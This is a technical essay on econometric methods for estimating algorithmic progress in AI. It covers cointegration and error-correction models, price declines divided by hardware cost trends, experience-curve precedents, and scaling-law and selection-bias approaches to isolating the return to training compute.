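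If both series have unit roots, the analyst can apply the Engle–Granger test by regressing capability on log compute and then running a Dickey–Fuller test on the residuals. Residuals that keep returning to zero indicate cointegration.

This test needs its own critical values because least squares chooses the slope that minimizes the squared residuals, which makes them look stable even when the series are unrelated. For samples of 100, Engle and Granger's simulations gave a 5% critical value of 3.17 for the augmented test. A t-statistic of 2.5, which would be strong evidence in an ordinary regression, is therefore too small to reject the hypothesis of no cointegration at the 5% level.

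The critical value also depends on the sample size and on whether the series drift. MacKinnon (2010), in *Critical Values for Cointegration Tests*, warns that the standard tables can be quite misleading for series with drift and recommends adding a linear time trend to the regression. Because AI capability and compute both drift upwards, the version with a trend is the natural choice. But here, adding the trend also means making an assumption about algorithms, as the algebra below shows.

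Johansen's test handles several series at once and can find more than one long-run relation among them. It models the change in every series as a function of the previous levels of all of them:

ΔX_t = Π·X_{t−1} + earlier changes + noise

X is the list of series and Π is a table of coefficients. The rank of Π, or number of independent rows, equals the number of long-run relations. *Can Renewable Energy Mitigate Inflationary Pressures from Energy Imports?* (2026), a study of Türkiye, uses both versions of the test. The trace test starts from the hypothesis of no relations and works upwards, while the maximum-eigenvalue test checks whether the data support one more relation than already assumed.

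An analyst using Johansen's test here would have to leave out at least one part of training compute. Including log compute and all of its parts would produce a long-run relation that reflects only the accounting identity.

### The error-correction equation

Engle and Granger show that cointegrated series always have an error-correction form, which describes how they return to their long-run relation. For capability, a simple version is:

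ΔK_t = m + λ·u_{t−1} + β·Δc_t + φ·ΔK_{t−1} + ε_t

u_{t−1} = K_{t−1} − μ − γ·c_{t−1} − δ·(t−1)

The term u is the gap between actual capability and the level that the long-run relation implies. In that relation, μ is a constant, γ is the return to compute, and δ is the slope of the linear time trend, if the analyst includes one. In the upper equation, m is average growth that the other terms do not explain, β measures the immediate response to a change in compute, φ measures how much of the previous period's growth carries over, and ε is the new shock.

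The coefficient λ measures how quickly the gap closes. If λ is −0.3 and capability is 4 points above its long-run level, growth next quarter will be 1.2 points lower than it otherwise would be. If nothing else changes, half the gap closes in about two quarters. If neither capability nor compute responds to the gap, it has no tendency to close, and the series are not cointegrated.

### What algorithms do to the residual

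Whether capability and compute are cointegrated depends on how algorithmic efficiency behaves. Adding a noise term e to the earlier capability equation gives:

K_t = μ + γ(c_t + a_t) + e_t

Assume that compute has a stochastic trend and that the noise is temporary. Suppose first that algorithmic efficiency follows its own independent random walk, with average growth g_a and a shock η each period. Subtracting the contribution of compute leaves:

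K_t − γc_t = (μ + γa_0) + γg_a·t + γ(η_1 + η_2 + … + η_t) + e_t

The accumulated shocks to algorithms never fade, so the residual has a unit root. Changing the coefficient on compute would not remove the unit root, because the shocks to algorithms are unrelated to the shocks to compute. Capability and compute are therefore not cointegrated, even though compute has a real effect on capability. Adding a linear time trend removes γg_a·t but leaves the accumulated shocks.

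Now suppose that algorithmic efficiency follows a straight line, apart from temporary departures v:

K_t − γc_t − γg_a·t = (μ + γa_0) + γv_t + e_t

Every term on the right is constant or temporary, so capability and compute are cointegrated around a linear time trend. The slope on time is δ = γg_a, so dividing it by γ gives g_a, the rate of algorithmic progress. Including the trend lets us recover γ only because we assumed that algorithmic progress is deterministic.

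That assumption is hard to defend in full. Laboratories keep using a good technique once they find it, so an unusually large advance should raise efficiency permanently, as in a random walk. But if researchers would have found the technique a year later anyway, an early discovery leaves less to discover the following year, and efficiency drifts back towards the straight line.

The data could easily fail to distinguish these possibilities. If a typical quarterly shock to algorithmic efficiency is 0.05 orders of magnitude and γ is 12, the accumulated shocks will typically come to about 2.4 points after four years, which is close to the measurement error in a single recent ECI score.

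Engle and Granger found that American wages and prices were not cointegrated over three decades. They suggested that the two might be cointegrated if a third series, such as productivity, were included. For capability and compute, the missing third series is algorithmic efficiency, which no one observes directly.

| If algorithmic efficiency… | Capability and compute alone | With a time line added | Slope on compute |
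|---|---|---|---|
| does not change | cointegrated | cointegrated | γ |
| follows a straight line, with temporary departures | not cointegrated | cointegrated | γ, if the line is included |
| follows an independent random walk | not cointegrated | not cointegrated | unreliable |
| rises in proportion to compute | cointegrated | cointegrated | more than γ |

*Income, health, and spurious cointegration* (2024) notes that researchers commonly take cointegration as a sign of a genuine, causal relation. But even a genuine relation between capability and compute might not isolate the effect of compute. If compute growth drives algorithmic progress, the slope includes both compute's direct effect on capability and its indirect effect through algorithmic progress.

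### Why straight lines always cancel

Suppose that capability and compute both have deterministic trends, with temporary departures u and w:

K_t = k_0 + s·t + u_t

c_t = c_0 + g_c·t + w_t

Multiplying compute by s/g_c and subtracting it from capability gives:

K_t − (s/g_c)·c_t = constant + u_t − (s/g_c)·w_t

The time trend has disappeared, as it would for any two straight lines. Capability rises 14 points a year and compute rises 0.70 orders of magnitude a year, so the required coefficient is 20, the value of γ that implies no algorithmic progress. The result is not evidence for that conclusion, because any other steadily rising series would also cancel the capability trend. A series that grew by 0.10 orders of magnitude a year would need a coefficient of 140.

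If compute also has a stochastic trend, a single coefficient must cancel both the straight lines and the accumulated shocks to compute. A coefficient of 20 cancels the lines, but only γ cancels the shocks, and γ equals 20 only when algorithmic progress is zero. More generally, Engle and Granger point out that cointegration without a linear time trend requires the series' deterministic trends to be proportional.

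Adding a time line resolves the conflict but removes the information in the trends. The regression then gives the same estimate as one that uses only departures from each series' own line:

γ̂ = Σ(c̃_t·K̃_t) / Σ(c̃_t²)

The tildes mark those departures. This is the same regression of capability on compute and time in which near-collinearity was a problem earlier, so a cointegration test adds no new data about γ. The test helps the analyst judge whether the estimate reflects a lasting relation or a chance resemblance between two series with stochastic trends. A long enough sample would also make the estimate more precise, because compute with a stochastic trend departs further from a straight line over time.

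### Which series adjusts

If capability is unusually high for the amount of compute in use, the gap can close because capability grows more slowly for a while or because laboratories buy more compute. The error-correction equation above describes capability, and a similar equation with its own adjustment coefficient describes compute. If the coefficient in the compute equation is zero, compute does not respond to the gap, and econometricians call compute weakly exogenous. An analyst can then estimate the long-run relation from the capability equation alone without losing information.

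Engle and Granger's study of American consumption and income from 1947 to 1981 illustrates such a result. Consumption closed about 14% of the previous quarter's gap from the long-run relation. The figure for income was about 5% and not statistically significant, so income may have been weakly exogenous.

The reverse result is plausible in AI, since impressive models attract investment that pays for larger training runs. If compute alone adjusted, the long-run relation would describe how spending follows capability. It would be a poor basis for predicting how capability changes when an export ban or a chip shortage reduces compute.

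The choice of dates could affect this test. If an analyst dates compute by the training run and capability by the release, compute will appear to move first partly because of that choice.

### The experience-curve precedent

Researchers studying cost declines in other technologies have faced a similar problem. An experience curve, also called Wright's law, relates the log of a product's unit cost to the log of its cumulative production. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) studied these curves for 51 products and technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer. Their series run from 8 to 78 years, but about three-quarters have fewer than 20 annual observations, similar in length to the ECI frontier.

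They did not test rigorously for cointegration, mainly because unit-root and cointegration tests have uncertain properties in small samples. Their simpler checks gave little evidence of a stable relation in levels. In about half the cases, the Durbin–Watson statistic was lower than the R², a common warning sign of spurious regression. Dickey–Fuller tests on the residuals also generally suggested no cointegration. But tests with little power would often give that result even if the relation were real.

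Lafond and colleagues therefore modelled yearly changes:

change in log cost = ω × change in log cumulative production + shock

Under this model, shocks accumulate, so cost can drift permanently away from a fixed curve. They estimated ω from windows of five yearly changes and forecast costs in later years, treating the later production figures as known. The variance of a forecast τ years ahead is:

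σ² × [τ + (total future growth in production)² / (sum of squared past growth rates)]

Here σ² is the variance of a yearly shock, and growth is measured in logs. The first term in the brackets comes from future shocks, and the second comes from error in the estimate of ω. If production grows at a constant rate, the second term equals τ²/m, where m is the number of past changes. A five-year forecast from five past changes then has a variance of 10σ², half of it from estimation error. A model that extrapolates the cost trend over time has a variance of the same form. On the real data, forecasts based on production were only slightly better than forecasts based on time alone.

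The similarity has a mathematical explanation that Sahal pointed out in 1979. If cost falls exponentially at rate μ and cumulative production grows exponentially at rate r, eliminating time from the two equations gives:

log cost = constant + (μ/r) × log cumulative production

Two exponentials therefore always produce an apparent power law, whether or not one causes the other. For solar panels, log cost changed by −0.121 a year and log cumulative production by 0.318. The ratio is −0.38, which matches Lafond and colleagues' estimate of ω and means that cost fell by 23% with each doubling of production. Similarly, if AI's time horizon doubled every four months while training compute grew 5x a year, a log-log plot of horizon against compute would show a power law with an exponent of 1.3, even if all of the improvement came from algorithms.

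Using changes has one clear advantage for AI. If algorithmic efficiency follows an independent random walk, the capability equation becomes:

ΔK_t = γg_a + γ·Δc_t + γη_t + Δe_t

Only the latest shock remains. The slope is still γ, as long as shocks to algorithms are unrelated to changes in compute.

The regression needs an intercept, because the intercept represents steady algorithmic progress. Lafond and colleagues omitted it, and they acknowledge that differencing was therefore not a good solution to spurious regression, given how smoothly production grew. An AI regression without an intercept would give a slope of about 20 and attribute all progress to compute.

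Even with an intercept, the estimate could be very imprecise. For example, a sample might have 24 quarterly changes in which compute growth typically differs from its average by 0.15 orders of magnitude, almost as much as the average itself. If other influences typically move capability by 2 points a quarter, the standard error of γ is about 2.8. An estimate of 12 would then have a 95% interval from about 6 to 18, which corresponds to algorithmic progress of 1.2x to about 40x a year.

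Differencing also has a drawback if the series are cointegrated. Engle and Granger show that a model using only changes is then misspecified, because it leaves out their tendency to return to the long-run relation.

### How much a few dozen observations can show

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a relation that exists. Engle and Granger measured power in simulations with 100 observations, 5% critical values, and a known rate at which the gap between two cointegrated series shrank.

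| Test applied to the residual | 10% of the gap fades each period | 20% fades each period |
|---|---|---|
| Durbin–Watson | 20% | 66% |
| Dickey–Fuller | 15% | 59% |
| Augmented Dickey–Fuller | 11% | 31% |

The augmented test did much better in another set of simulations, where changes in the series depended on changes four periods earlier. It detected cointegration 61% of the time at the slower rate of adjustment and 90% at the faster one. Engle and Granger recommended it because its critical values were the most stable. But these simulations still had 100 observations and used the correct number of lags. With 24 quarters, a test with four lags would have only 19 usable rows to estimate five coefficients.

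For shorter samples, the power of the tests can be approximated by counting how many times the gap could halve during the period covered. When 10% of the gap fades each period, half is gone after 6.6 periods, so 100 observations contain about 15 half-lives. At the three-month half-life used earlier, the ECI frontier contains only 14 half-lives, so the tests would have roughly the same low power as in the middle column of the table. To match the right-hand column, the half-life would have to be about 40 days, which is shorter than the average time between record-setting models.

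When a cointegration test has low power, failing to find cointegration is only weak evidence against it. Suppose an analyst initially considers cointegration as likely as not, and the test has 15% power and a 5% false-positive rate. Failing to find cointegration lowers its probability only from 50% to 47%. Finding it would raise the probability to 75%, if the false-positive rate really were 5%.

Measurement error could make false positives more common. If one model's benchmark score is too high by chance, the next model's score usually won't have the same error. The residual then rises and falls back, which looks like a return to a long-run relation. Adding lags to the test reduces this problem but uses up observations, and a short series has few.

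Uneven spacing between records is a further problem because the standard test estimates a single rate of adjustment from one row to the next. If a deviation from the long-run relation had a half-life of three months, about 85% of it would remain if the next record came three weeks later, but only 7% would remain after the nearly twelve months between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

Analysts can at least calculate critical values for small samples. MacKinnon simulated tests with as few as 18 observations, which is also the number of ECI records, and fitted a formula that relates the critical value to sample size. When the formula fit poorly at 18, he left those results out. Accurate critical values control false positives in evenly spaced data like the data he simulated, but they don't make a weak test more powerful.

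METR's time-horizon series is longer, at seven years. If the half-life is three months, the series would contain 28 half-lives, which brings the power closer to the right-hand column. But a single relation is less likely to hold over that whole period. *Cointegration by Parts* (2026) deals with relations that hold during only part of a sample.

### Related applications

Guidetti, Leoncini and Macaluso (2026), in *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity*, tested pairs of patent series from 1980 to 2019 for cointegration. They found strong cointegration in China between core AI patents and patents for robots with built-in AI, and only limited links in the United States. These series are longer than any current series on AI capability, but most of their structural breaks came after 2010, so it is harder to assume that one relation held throughout.

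*Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a cointegrating regression to separate the effect of technology on stock prices from a possible bubble. It relates prices to productivity, investment in information technology and patents during the dot-com boom and the AI rally of 2020–2025. A test of parameter stability rejected constant coefficients in both periods, so the paper describes its method as a diagnostic that depends on its identifying assumptions, not as proof that speculation was absent. If a similar test on AI capability gave the same result, a value of γ estimated from earlier models might not apply to later ones.

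No published study appears to test for cointegration between AI capability and either training compute or hardware prices. Patent counts measure inventions and stock prices reflect expected profits, so neither measures how well AI systems perform. A researcher running such a test could follow Granger and Newbold's advice to estimate the relation in both levels and changes. If the two slopes differed by more than their errors could explain, the assumption that algorithmic progress follows a straight line would be one of the first to question.

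## Dividing AI price declines by hardware price declines

Only one published approach appears to use hardware prices directly to isolate algorithmic progress, and it measures the cost of running AI rather than its capability. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch, Mertens and Thompson measured how fast the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls, then divided that rate by the rate at which hardware gets cheaper. They attribute the result, about 3x a year, to algorithms. Because the score is fixed, the calculation does not need a value for γ, the return to training compute.

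### From token prices to a yearly factor

Companies that run language models charge by the token (a word or part of a word), with separate rates for the text a model reads and the text it writes. The rates used here come from archived copies of Artificial Analysis, a website that compares models, and cover April 2024 to autumn 2025. The price of running a whole benchmark is the lowest rate offered for a model multiplied by the number of tokens the model used in Epoch AI's benchmark tests. A reasoning model with cheap tokens but very long answers therefore counts as expensive.

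For each benchmark they fitted a regression:

log(price_it) = β₀ + β₁·logit(score_i) + β₂·t + ε_it

Here i is a model and t is the date in years. The logit, ln(score/(1 − score)), stretches differences near 0% and 100%. β₁ measures how much more a higher score costs, and β₂ is the yearly change in log price at a fixed score. If β₂ is −1.53, the price falls by a factor of 4.6 a year, so a benchmark run that cost $100 would cost about $22 a year later.

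The main sample contains only best-value models, which no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The authors also ran the regression on open-weight models alone. Anyone can download and run these models, so hosts have to compete on price. The authors therefore expect prices to stay close to hardware costs.

| Benchmark | Sample | Price decline a year (90% interval) | After dividing by hardware (90% interval) | Prices |
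|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Best-value, all | 5.3x (2.4–11.5) | 3.7x (1.7–8.1) | 53 |
| | Best-value, open-weight | 4.6x (2.2–9.6) | 3.2x (1.5–6.8) | 35 |
| | Every open-weight model | 1.2x (0.6–2.4) | 0.85x (0.4–1.7) | 72 |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | Best-value, all | 11.7x (5.3–25.9) | 8.2x (3.7–18.1) | 42 |
| | Best-value, open-weight | 4.7x (1.9–11.3) | 3.3x (1.4–7.9) | 30 |
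| | Every open-weight model | 2.7x (1.4–5.2) | 1.9x (1.0–3.6) | 55 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | Best-value, all | 4.7x (0.7–32.2) | 3.3x (0.5–22.5) | 13 |

The headline figure of 3x comes from the two best-value, open-weight rows. Its uncertainty is large. On GPQA Diamond, the interval for how long the computation needed for a fixed score takes to halve includes both four months and 19 months. In a work-in-progress post on the same question, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues gave a range of 3x to 10x.

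Even these intervals may be too narrow. The regression treats each price as independent evidence, but the full GPQA Diamond sample has 138 prices for only 93 models, because a model appears again when its price changes.

The choice of sample affects the result more than any other step. With every open-weight model included, the GPQA Diamond price fell only 1.2x a year, more slowly than the price of hardware, so the division implies that algorithms got slightly worse. The authors reasonably argue that many developers optimise for goals other than price, such as speed. But the best-value sample, like a best-so-far capability record, can appear to show steady progress when there is only random variation. The authors also kept price cuts but left out price increases, which they attribute to cheap hosts dropping old models.

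A single rate also hides large differences between levels of performance. Among models grouped by GPQA Diamond score, the price fell 31x a year in the highest-scoring group and 1.7x in the lowest. Dividing both by the same hardware rate would leave declines of 22x and 1.2x a year.

### What the remainder contains

The price of running a benchmark can be written as an identity:

price = m × F / (h × u)

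F is the number of operations the benchmark requires, h is hardware price-performance, u is utilisation, and m is the ratio of price to cost. Dividing the price decline by the growth of h leaves the combined effect of F, u and m. This remainder measures algorithmic progress only if u and m stay constant, the hardware rate describes the same period, and hardware savings pass fully into prices.

Full pass-through is unlikely if chips are only part of a host's costs. If chips make up 60% of costs and the other 40% does not fall, a 1.49x improvement in chip price-performance lowers total cost by a factor of only 1.25, which is 55% of the hardware gain in logs. The percentage might be higher because newer chips usually also need less electricity per operation.

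The periods don't match well either. The hardware adjustment uses Rahman's 2024 estimate, which Epoch AI based on the release prices of leading chips and their servers, but most of the AI prices are from after it. In Epoch AI's newer series, chips sold in 2025 delivered 91% more performance per dollar than those sold in 2024. That rate may be too high for this adjustment because it describes new purchases rather than the hardware that hosts were using.

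Margins on open-weight models can be large as long as they are stable. If hosts charged 1.5 times their costs at the start of a year and 1.2 times at the end, that alone would cut prices by a factor of 1.25, and removing this effect would reduce the 3.2x to 2.6x. Using the lowest available price adds to the problem, because that price tends to fall as the number of hosts grows, say from three to ten, even if typical costs stay the same.

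Evidence from after the study's period suggests that margins can change quickly. Fortune (2026) reported in early September that OpenAI's effective price had fallen 38% since 1 August and Anthropic's 22%. Chips didn't improve that much in that time, though customers switching to cheaper models could also have lowered the effective prices. Fortune also described a price war among Chinese companies including DeepSeek, whose models are open-weight, so restricting the estimate to open models doesn't fully remove the effect of changing margins.

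Utilisation could change for reasons unrelated to algorithms. Hosts process users' requests in batches, which they can fill more completely as demand grows. A rise in utilisation from 20% to 30% would cut the cost of each answer on the same chips by a factor of 1.5, and adjusting for it would reduce the estimate from 3.2x to 2.1x. If better serving software caused the rise instead, it would reasonably count as algorithmic progress.

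### A coefficient fixed at one

The division resembles the earlier problem of one slope and two unknowns. Write the price P of a fixed score as:

log P_t = μ − θ·log h_t − δ·t + e_t

θ is the pass-through, meaning the share of a hardware improvement, in logs, that reaches the price, and δ is the rate of algorithmic progress in natural logs. If log h grows at a steady rate g_h, the price falls at a rate of θg_h + δ. The regression estimates only this total. Dividing by the hardware trend is the same as setting θ = 1 and solving for δ, so the data play no part in choosing the long-run coefficient on hardware.

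This still improves on the capability equation in one respect. There are economic reasons to expect θ to lie between 0 and 1, whereas neither the aggregate data nor theory narrowed γ much within the range from 0 to 20. With hardware growing at 1.49x a year, the limits on θ put the remainder between 3.1x and 4.6x for open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, before accounting for statistical error.

The hardware rate also needs correcting. *The Price of Progress* assumes that hardware costs fall 30% a year, so its factors before and after the adjustment differ by 1.43, or 1/0.7. But Rahman's title refers to performance per dollar improving by around 30%, which means that costs fall 23% and the divisor should be about 1.30. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reuses the 3.22x estimate and describes the hardware component as about 1.3x, although that estimate came from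 dividing by 1.43.

The table below starts from the 4.6x price decline for best-value, open-weight models on GPQA Diamond. Half pass-through means dividing it by the square root of the hardware rate.

| Hardware rate a year | Remainder, full pass-through | Remainder, half pass-through | Hardware's share of the log price decline, full / half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30x (Rahman's title) | 3.5x | 4.0x | 17% / 9% |
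| 1.43x (used in the study) | 3.2x | 3.9x | 23% / 12% |
| 1.49x (Epoch AI, 2023–2025) | 3.1x | 3.8x | 26% / 13% |
| 2x (Epoch AI, after mid-2024) | 2.3x | 3.3x | 45% / 23% |

The remainder varies from 2.3x to 4.0x, well inside the study's 90% interval of 1.5x to 6.8x. Hardware's share varies much more, from 9% to 45%. The method is therefore better at showing that algorithms made AI cheaper than at measuring hardware's contribution.

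An error-correction model could estimate θ instead of assuming its value. The analyst would need a regular series of prices for a fixed score and a matching series of what hosts pay for hardware, such as hourly rental rates. Both must cover a period in which hardware prices departed noticeably from their trend. The analyst could then test whether θ = 1.

The available data series are far too short for this. The study covers about 20 months, and only seven quarters of Epoch AI's chip series overlap with it. Causation could also run the other way, since a surge in demand for AI can raise both chip rental rates and AI prices. In that case, the estimate of θ would be too large.

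Following one open-weight model over time would help, because its design stays the same while hardware prices, serving software and margins change. Comparing hosts that run that model on different chips would help too.

### Following the whole market

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) provides some indirect evidence on pass-through. Zhu assembled 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers and built two kinds of price index. One tracks each model's price for as long as it stays on sale. The other is quality-adjusted. It comes from regressing log price on a model's estimated capability and on the month, so the month coefficients show how prices change at a fixed capability.

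From January 2025 to July 2026, prices of models already on sale fell by 0.07 a year in logs, or about 7%, which is slower than any of the hardware rates above. If buyers received the savings from cheaper chips, they did so mostly by switching to new models. New models also bring better algorithms, so the effects of cheaper chips and better algorithms on prices are hard to separate.

Zhu's quality-adjusted price per token fell by 0.51 a year in logs (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), or about 1.7x a year. This is much slower than the 4.6x decline for best-value open-weight models. Zhu's index covers the whole market rather than the cheapest way to reach each score, and it does not count how many tokens a task takes. Dividing 1.7x by the 1.49x hardware price decline would leave about 1.1x for algorithms and all other factors.

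*The Price of Progress* measures something closer to the price of a completed task. Zhu multiplied each model's price by the number of tokens it used on a fixed set of tests and estimated the trend with three windows. Short windows let the premium for capability change over time, while the pooled version holds it constant.

| Window | Months covered | Yearly change in log price (95% interval) | Equivalent |
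|---|---|---|---|
| All months pooled | April 2025–July 2026 | +0.31 (−0.61 to +1.45) | 36% rise |
| 7 months | September 2025–July 2026 | +0.79 (−0.16 to +1.75) | 120% rise |
| 13 months, chosen in advance | March–July 2026 | −0.48 (−1.45 to +0.62) | 38% fall |

The sign depends on the window, and every interval includes zero. The series also start in different months, because a rolling window produces no estimate until it is full. Another weakness is that Artificial Analysis measured token use only in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to every earlier month.

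In the first version, Zhu reported that the price per task had stopped falling and treated the gap between the per-token and per-task trends as established. He withdrew the per-task result in the revised version. Zhu still considers it established that the quality-adjusted price per token fell several times faster than the prices of continuing models. He is less certain about the size of that decline, which ranges from 0.34 to 0.89 a year depending on the treatment of measurement error and the set of benchmarks. Two of the 18 monthly changes account for half of the total decline, and the index did not fall in the last seven months.

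Estimates based on the cheapest way to reach a score are much higher. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman and Emberson, 2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen 13x a year since 2023. The calculation finds the cheapest way to reach each score at each date, using five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). Dividing 13x by 1.49x would leave almost 9x. Zhu's per-task data include only 14 of the 87 models on that cost frontier, so they can't be used to test the estimate.

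Prices also fall fastest just after a capability first appears. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the report found that costs fall about 66% a quarter at first (75x a year) and 32% a quarter after two years (4.7x a year). One explanation in the report is that sellers can charge more for a new capability while it is scarce, until competition removes that premium. If so, much of the early decline is a fall in margins, and the later rate is a better guide to technical progress. Dividing 4.7x by the 1.49x decline in hardware prices gives 3.1x, close to the estimate for open-weight models.

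### Progress in running models

Even a perfect version of this method would measure the drop in computation needed to *run* a model at a given level of performance, which may differ from the drop for *training* one. Epoch AI gives several reasons why running costs fall. Developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones (distillation), better serving software lowers the cost of each token, and models use fewer tokens to reason. For example, Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning is much less wordy than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

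Some of these methods don't save training compute. Distillation requires someone to train the larger model first. A developer can also spend more on training to spend less on use. Suppose a model with half as many parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) reaches the same score after training on four times as much text. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times text, so it doubles, while each token costs about half as much to generate. A price-based estimate would show a twofold improvement in efficiency even though training had become half as efficient.

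Published estimates for the two kinds of progress are close. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the 3x with an earlier estimate that training compute for a fixed performance halves every 8 months, and with Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about 4x a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats the price-based and pre-training rates as agreeing and gives the price-based rate half the weight in a pooled estimate. But the agreement is weak evidence that the two rates are the same, because the price-based interval runs from 1.5x to 6.8x and the pre-training estimate comes mostly from earlier years.

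Although a fixed score gets cheaper to reach, *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running the best-scoring model rose 3x to 18x a year, depending on the benchmark. A regression on training compute would miss this rise. Among best-value models on GPQA Diamond, scores improved by 1.30 logit units a year, but by only 0.68 once the regression controlled for the price of the run, so about half of the improvement was associated with more expensive runs. On Mock AIME, the figures were 2.6 and 2.2, so higher prices explained much less of the improvement.

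## Estimating the effect of compute from differences between models

Estimating γ, which the price method does not do, requires models that differ in compute but not in the quality of their algorithms. A frontier series rarely includes such models, but developers release many models each month, from small ones that run on a laptop to the largest a company can afford to train. If algorithms improve at the same pace for everyone, models released in the same month share the same algorithms, and differences between their scores come from compute.

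Comparing models this way provides much more variation in compute. In the earlier example, frontier compute typically departed from its trend by a factor of 1.4, or about 0.15 orders of magnitude. If models released at the same time typically differ from their average by an order of magnitude, the spread is about seven times wider, and with the same number of models and the same noise, the standard error of γ would be about seven times smaller.

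Getting this precision requires the additional assumption that developers who use more compute don't also have better or worse algorithms than their rivals.

### Crossing old and new methods

An experimenter can avoid that assumption by testing every combination of old and new hardware and software. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) did this in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* for SAT solvers, which are programs that check whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. They ran three older and three newer solvers on a computer from 1999 and on one from 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 problems. The table shows the average number solved by each group of three solvers, with the range across the group.

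| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Older solvers (1996–2003) | 53 (37–73) | 80 (71–93) |
| Newer solvers (2016–2019) | 94 (77–106) | 191 (188–195) |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better than old solvers on the new one, so algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware. But the size of each contribution depends on which we count first. Switching to new solvers solved 41 more problems on the old computer and 111 more on the new one, while switching to the new computer solved 27 more with old solvers and 97 more with new ones. About half of the total gain of 138 problems required both improvements.

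The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides such a total by averaging each factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors. Under this rule, algorithms account for 76 problems, or 55% of the gain, and hardware for 62. Shares of a change in benchmark scores also depend on the order in which the factors are added, unlike the log shares in the accounting identity.

Hardware and algorithms also weren't entirely separate in this experiment. Fichte and colleagues note that programmers can tune a solver to the features of new chips. MapleSat was the best solver on the 2019 computer but the weakest of the three newer solvers on the 1999 computer. The researchers also chose problems that the old solvers had some chance of solving, and they warn that the results might not apply to other problem sets.

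An equivalent AI experiment would test old and new training methods, each with small and large compute budgets. It wouldn't need old chips, because training compute counts operations regardless of which chip performs them. But running an old method with a modern budget would be expensive. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have likely exceeded 10^26 FLOP. A run of that size would occupy the hypothetical company's 10,000 chips for about 290 days and would probably produce an inferior model. Outsiders also can't run the newest methods, because leading developers keep many details secret.

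Experiments on language models have therefore stayed small, and they find less progress than studies of historical data. Small-scale tests in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* accounted for less than 10x of an estimated 22,000x gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, possibly because some gains grow with scale. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates progress of about 1.6x a year when the amount of data and model size are fixed.

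### Adding time to a scaling law

The 22,000x figure comes from the 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, the starting point for most later work. They began with a scaling law, an equation that predicts how well a language model performs from its size and the amount of text it learns from:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited N and D. The exponents α and β determine how quickly larger models and more data reduce the loss.

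To represent algorithmic progress, they replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow exponentially:

effective N = N·e^(n·t)

effective D = D·e^(d·t)

Here t is the publication date in years, and n and d are the rates at which algorithms make parameters and data more productive. Training compute is approximately 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the combined rate n + d even if actual compute stays the same. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data doubled every 12 months, the compute needed for a fixed loss would halve every 8 months.

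"Algorithmic progress in language models" uses a dataset of more than 400 models evaluated on three standard collections of text. The analysis covers the 231 that had the necessary information, whose training compute varied by more than eight orders of magnitude. About 90 versions of the equation were compared by how well they predicted models left out of the fit. In the chosen version, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Combining the ten best versions gave 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6.

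The paper lists the overlap between scaling and better algorithms among its limitations, and comparing models of different sizes published at similar dates only partly overcomes it. The precision of the results depends heavily on the full sample. Excluding models that use the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, gave a central estimate of 8.8 months for the halving time of the compute requirement, but the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time means that the compute requirement rose.

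The share of progress due to algorithms also depends on how we measure it. Extrapolating the estimated rate from 2014 to 2023 gives the 22,000x gain, while actual compute grew roughly a million-fold. On a log scale, algorithms then account for about 42% of the growth in effective compute. Ho and colleagues also calculated Shapley shares of the improvement in predictions between pairs of models. Algorithms accounted for 19% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network, an older design, to GPT-3, 41% from the same network to a 2016 model, and only 5% from an early 2018 transformer to GPT-2 a year later.

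The same approach earlier gave a halving time of 9 months for image classifiers, with an interval of 4 to 25 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* pools this estimate with the one for language models. Averaging the two reduces random error but would not remove a bias common to both. In both cases, the method assumes that a model's algorithms depend on the date and not on who trained it.

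### When laboratories choose compute knowing their algorithms

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects to that assumption. Laboratories can test their methods in small experiments before deciding how large a model to train. If the results affect that decision, compute is related to differences in algorithmic quality that the analyst can't see.

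Whitfill derives the bias for dataset size, but the algebra is the same for compute. In the earlier notation, let ε be the amount by which a laboratory's algorithms are better than average for their date:

K = μ + γ(c + g_a·t + ε)

An analyst who regresses capability on log compute and time leaves ε out. Now let ρ be the difference in ε that typically accompanies one extra order of magnitude of compute among models of the same date:

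ρ = Cov(c, ε) / (variance of c around its time trend)

A model with ten times more compute than usual gains γ from the compute and a further γρ from its better algorithms. The regression attributes both to compute, so in a large sample

γ̂ = γ(1 + ρ)

The total trend in capability is γ(g_c + g_a), and the analyst calculates algorithmic progress by dividing that trend by γ̂ and subtracting compute growth:

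ĝ_a = (g_c + g_a)/(1 + ρ) − g_c

If laboratories with more compute also have better algorithms, ρ is positive and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. If they have worse algorithms, ρ is negative and the estimate is too high. (The result requires ρ to be above −1, because otherwise the estimated return to compute would be zero or negative.)

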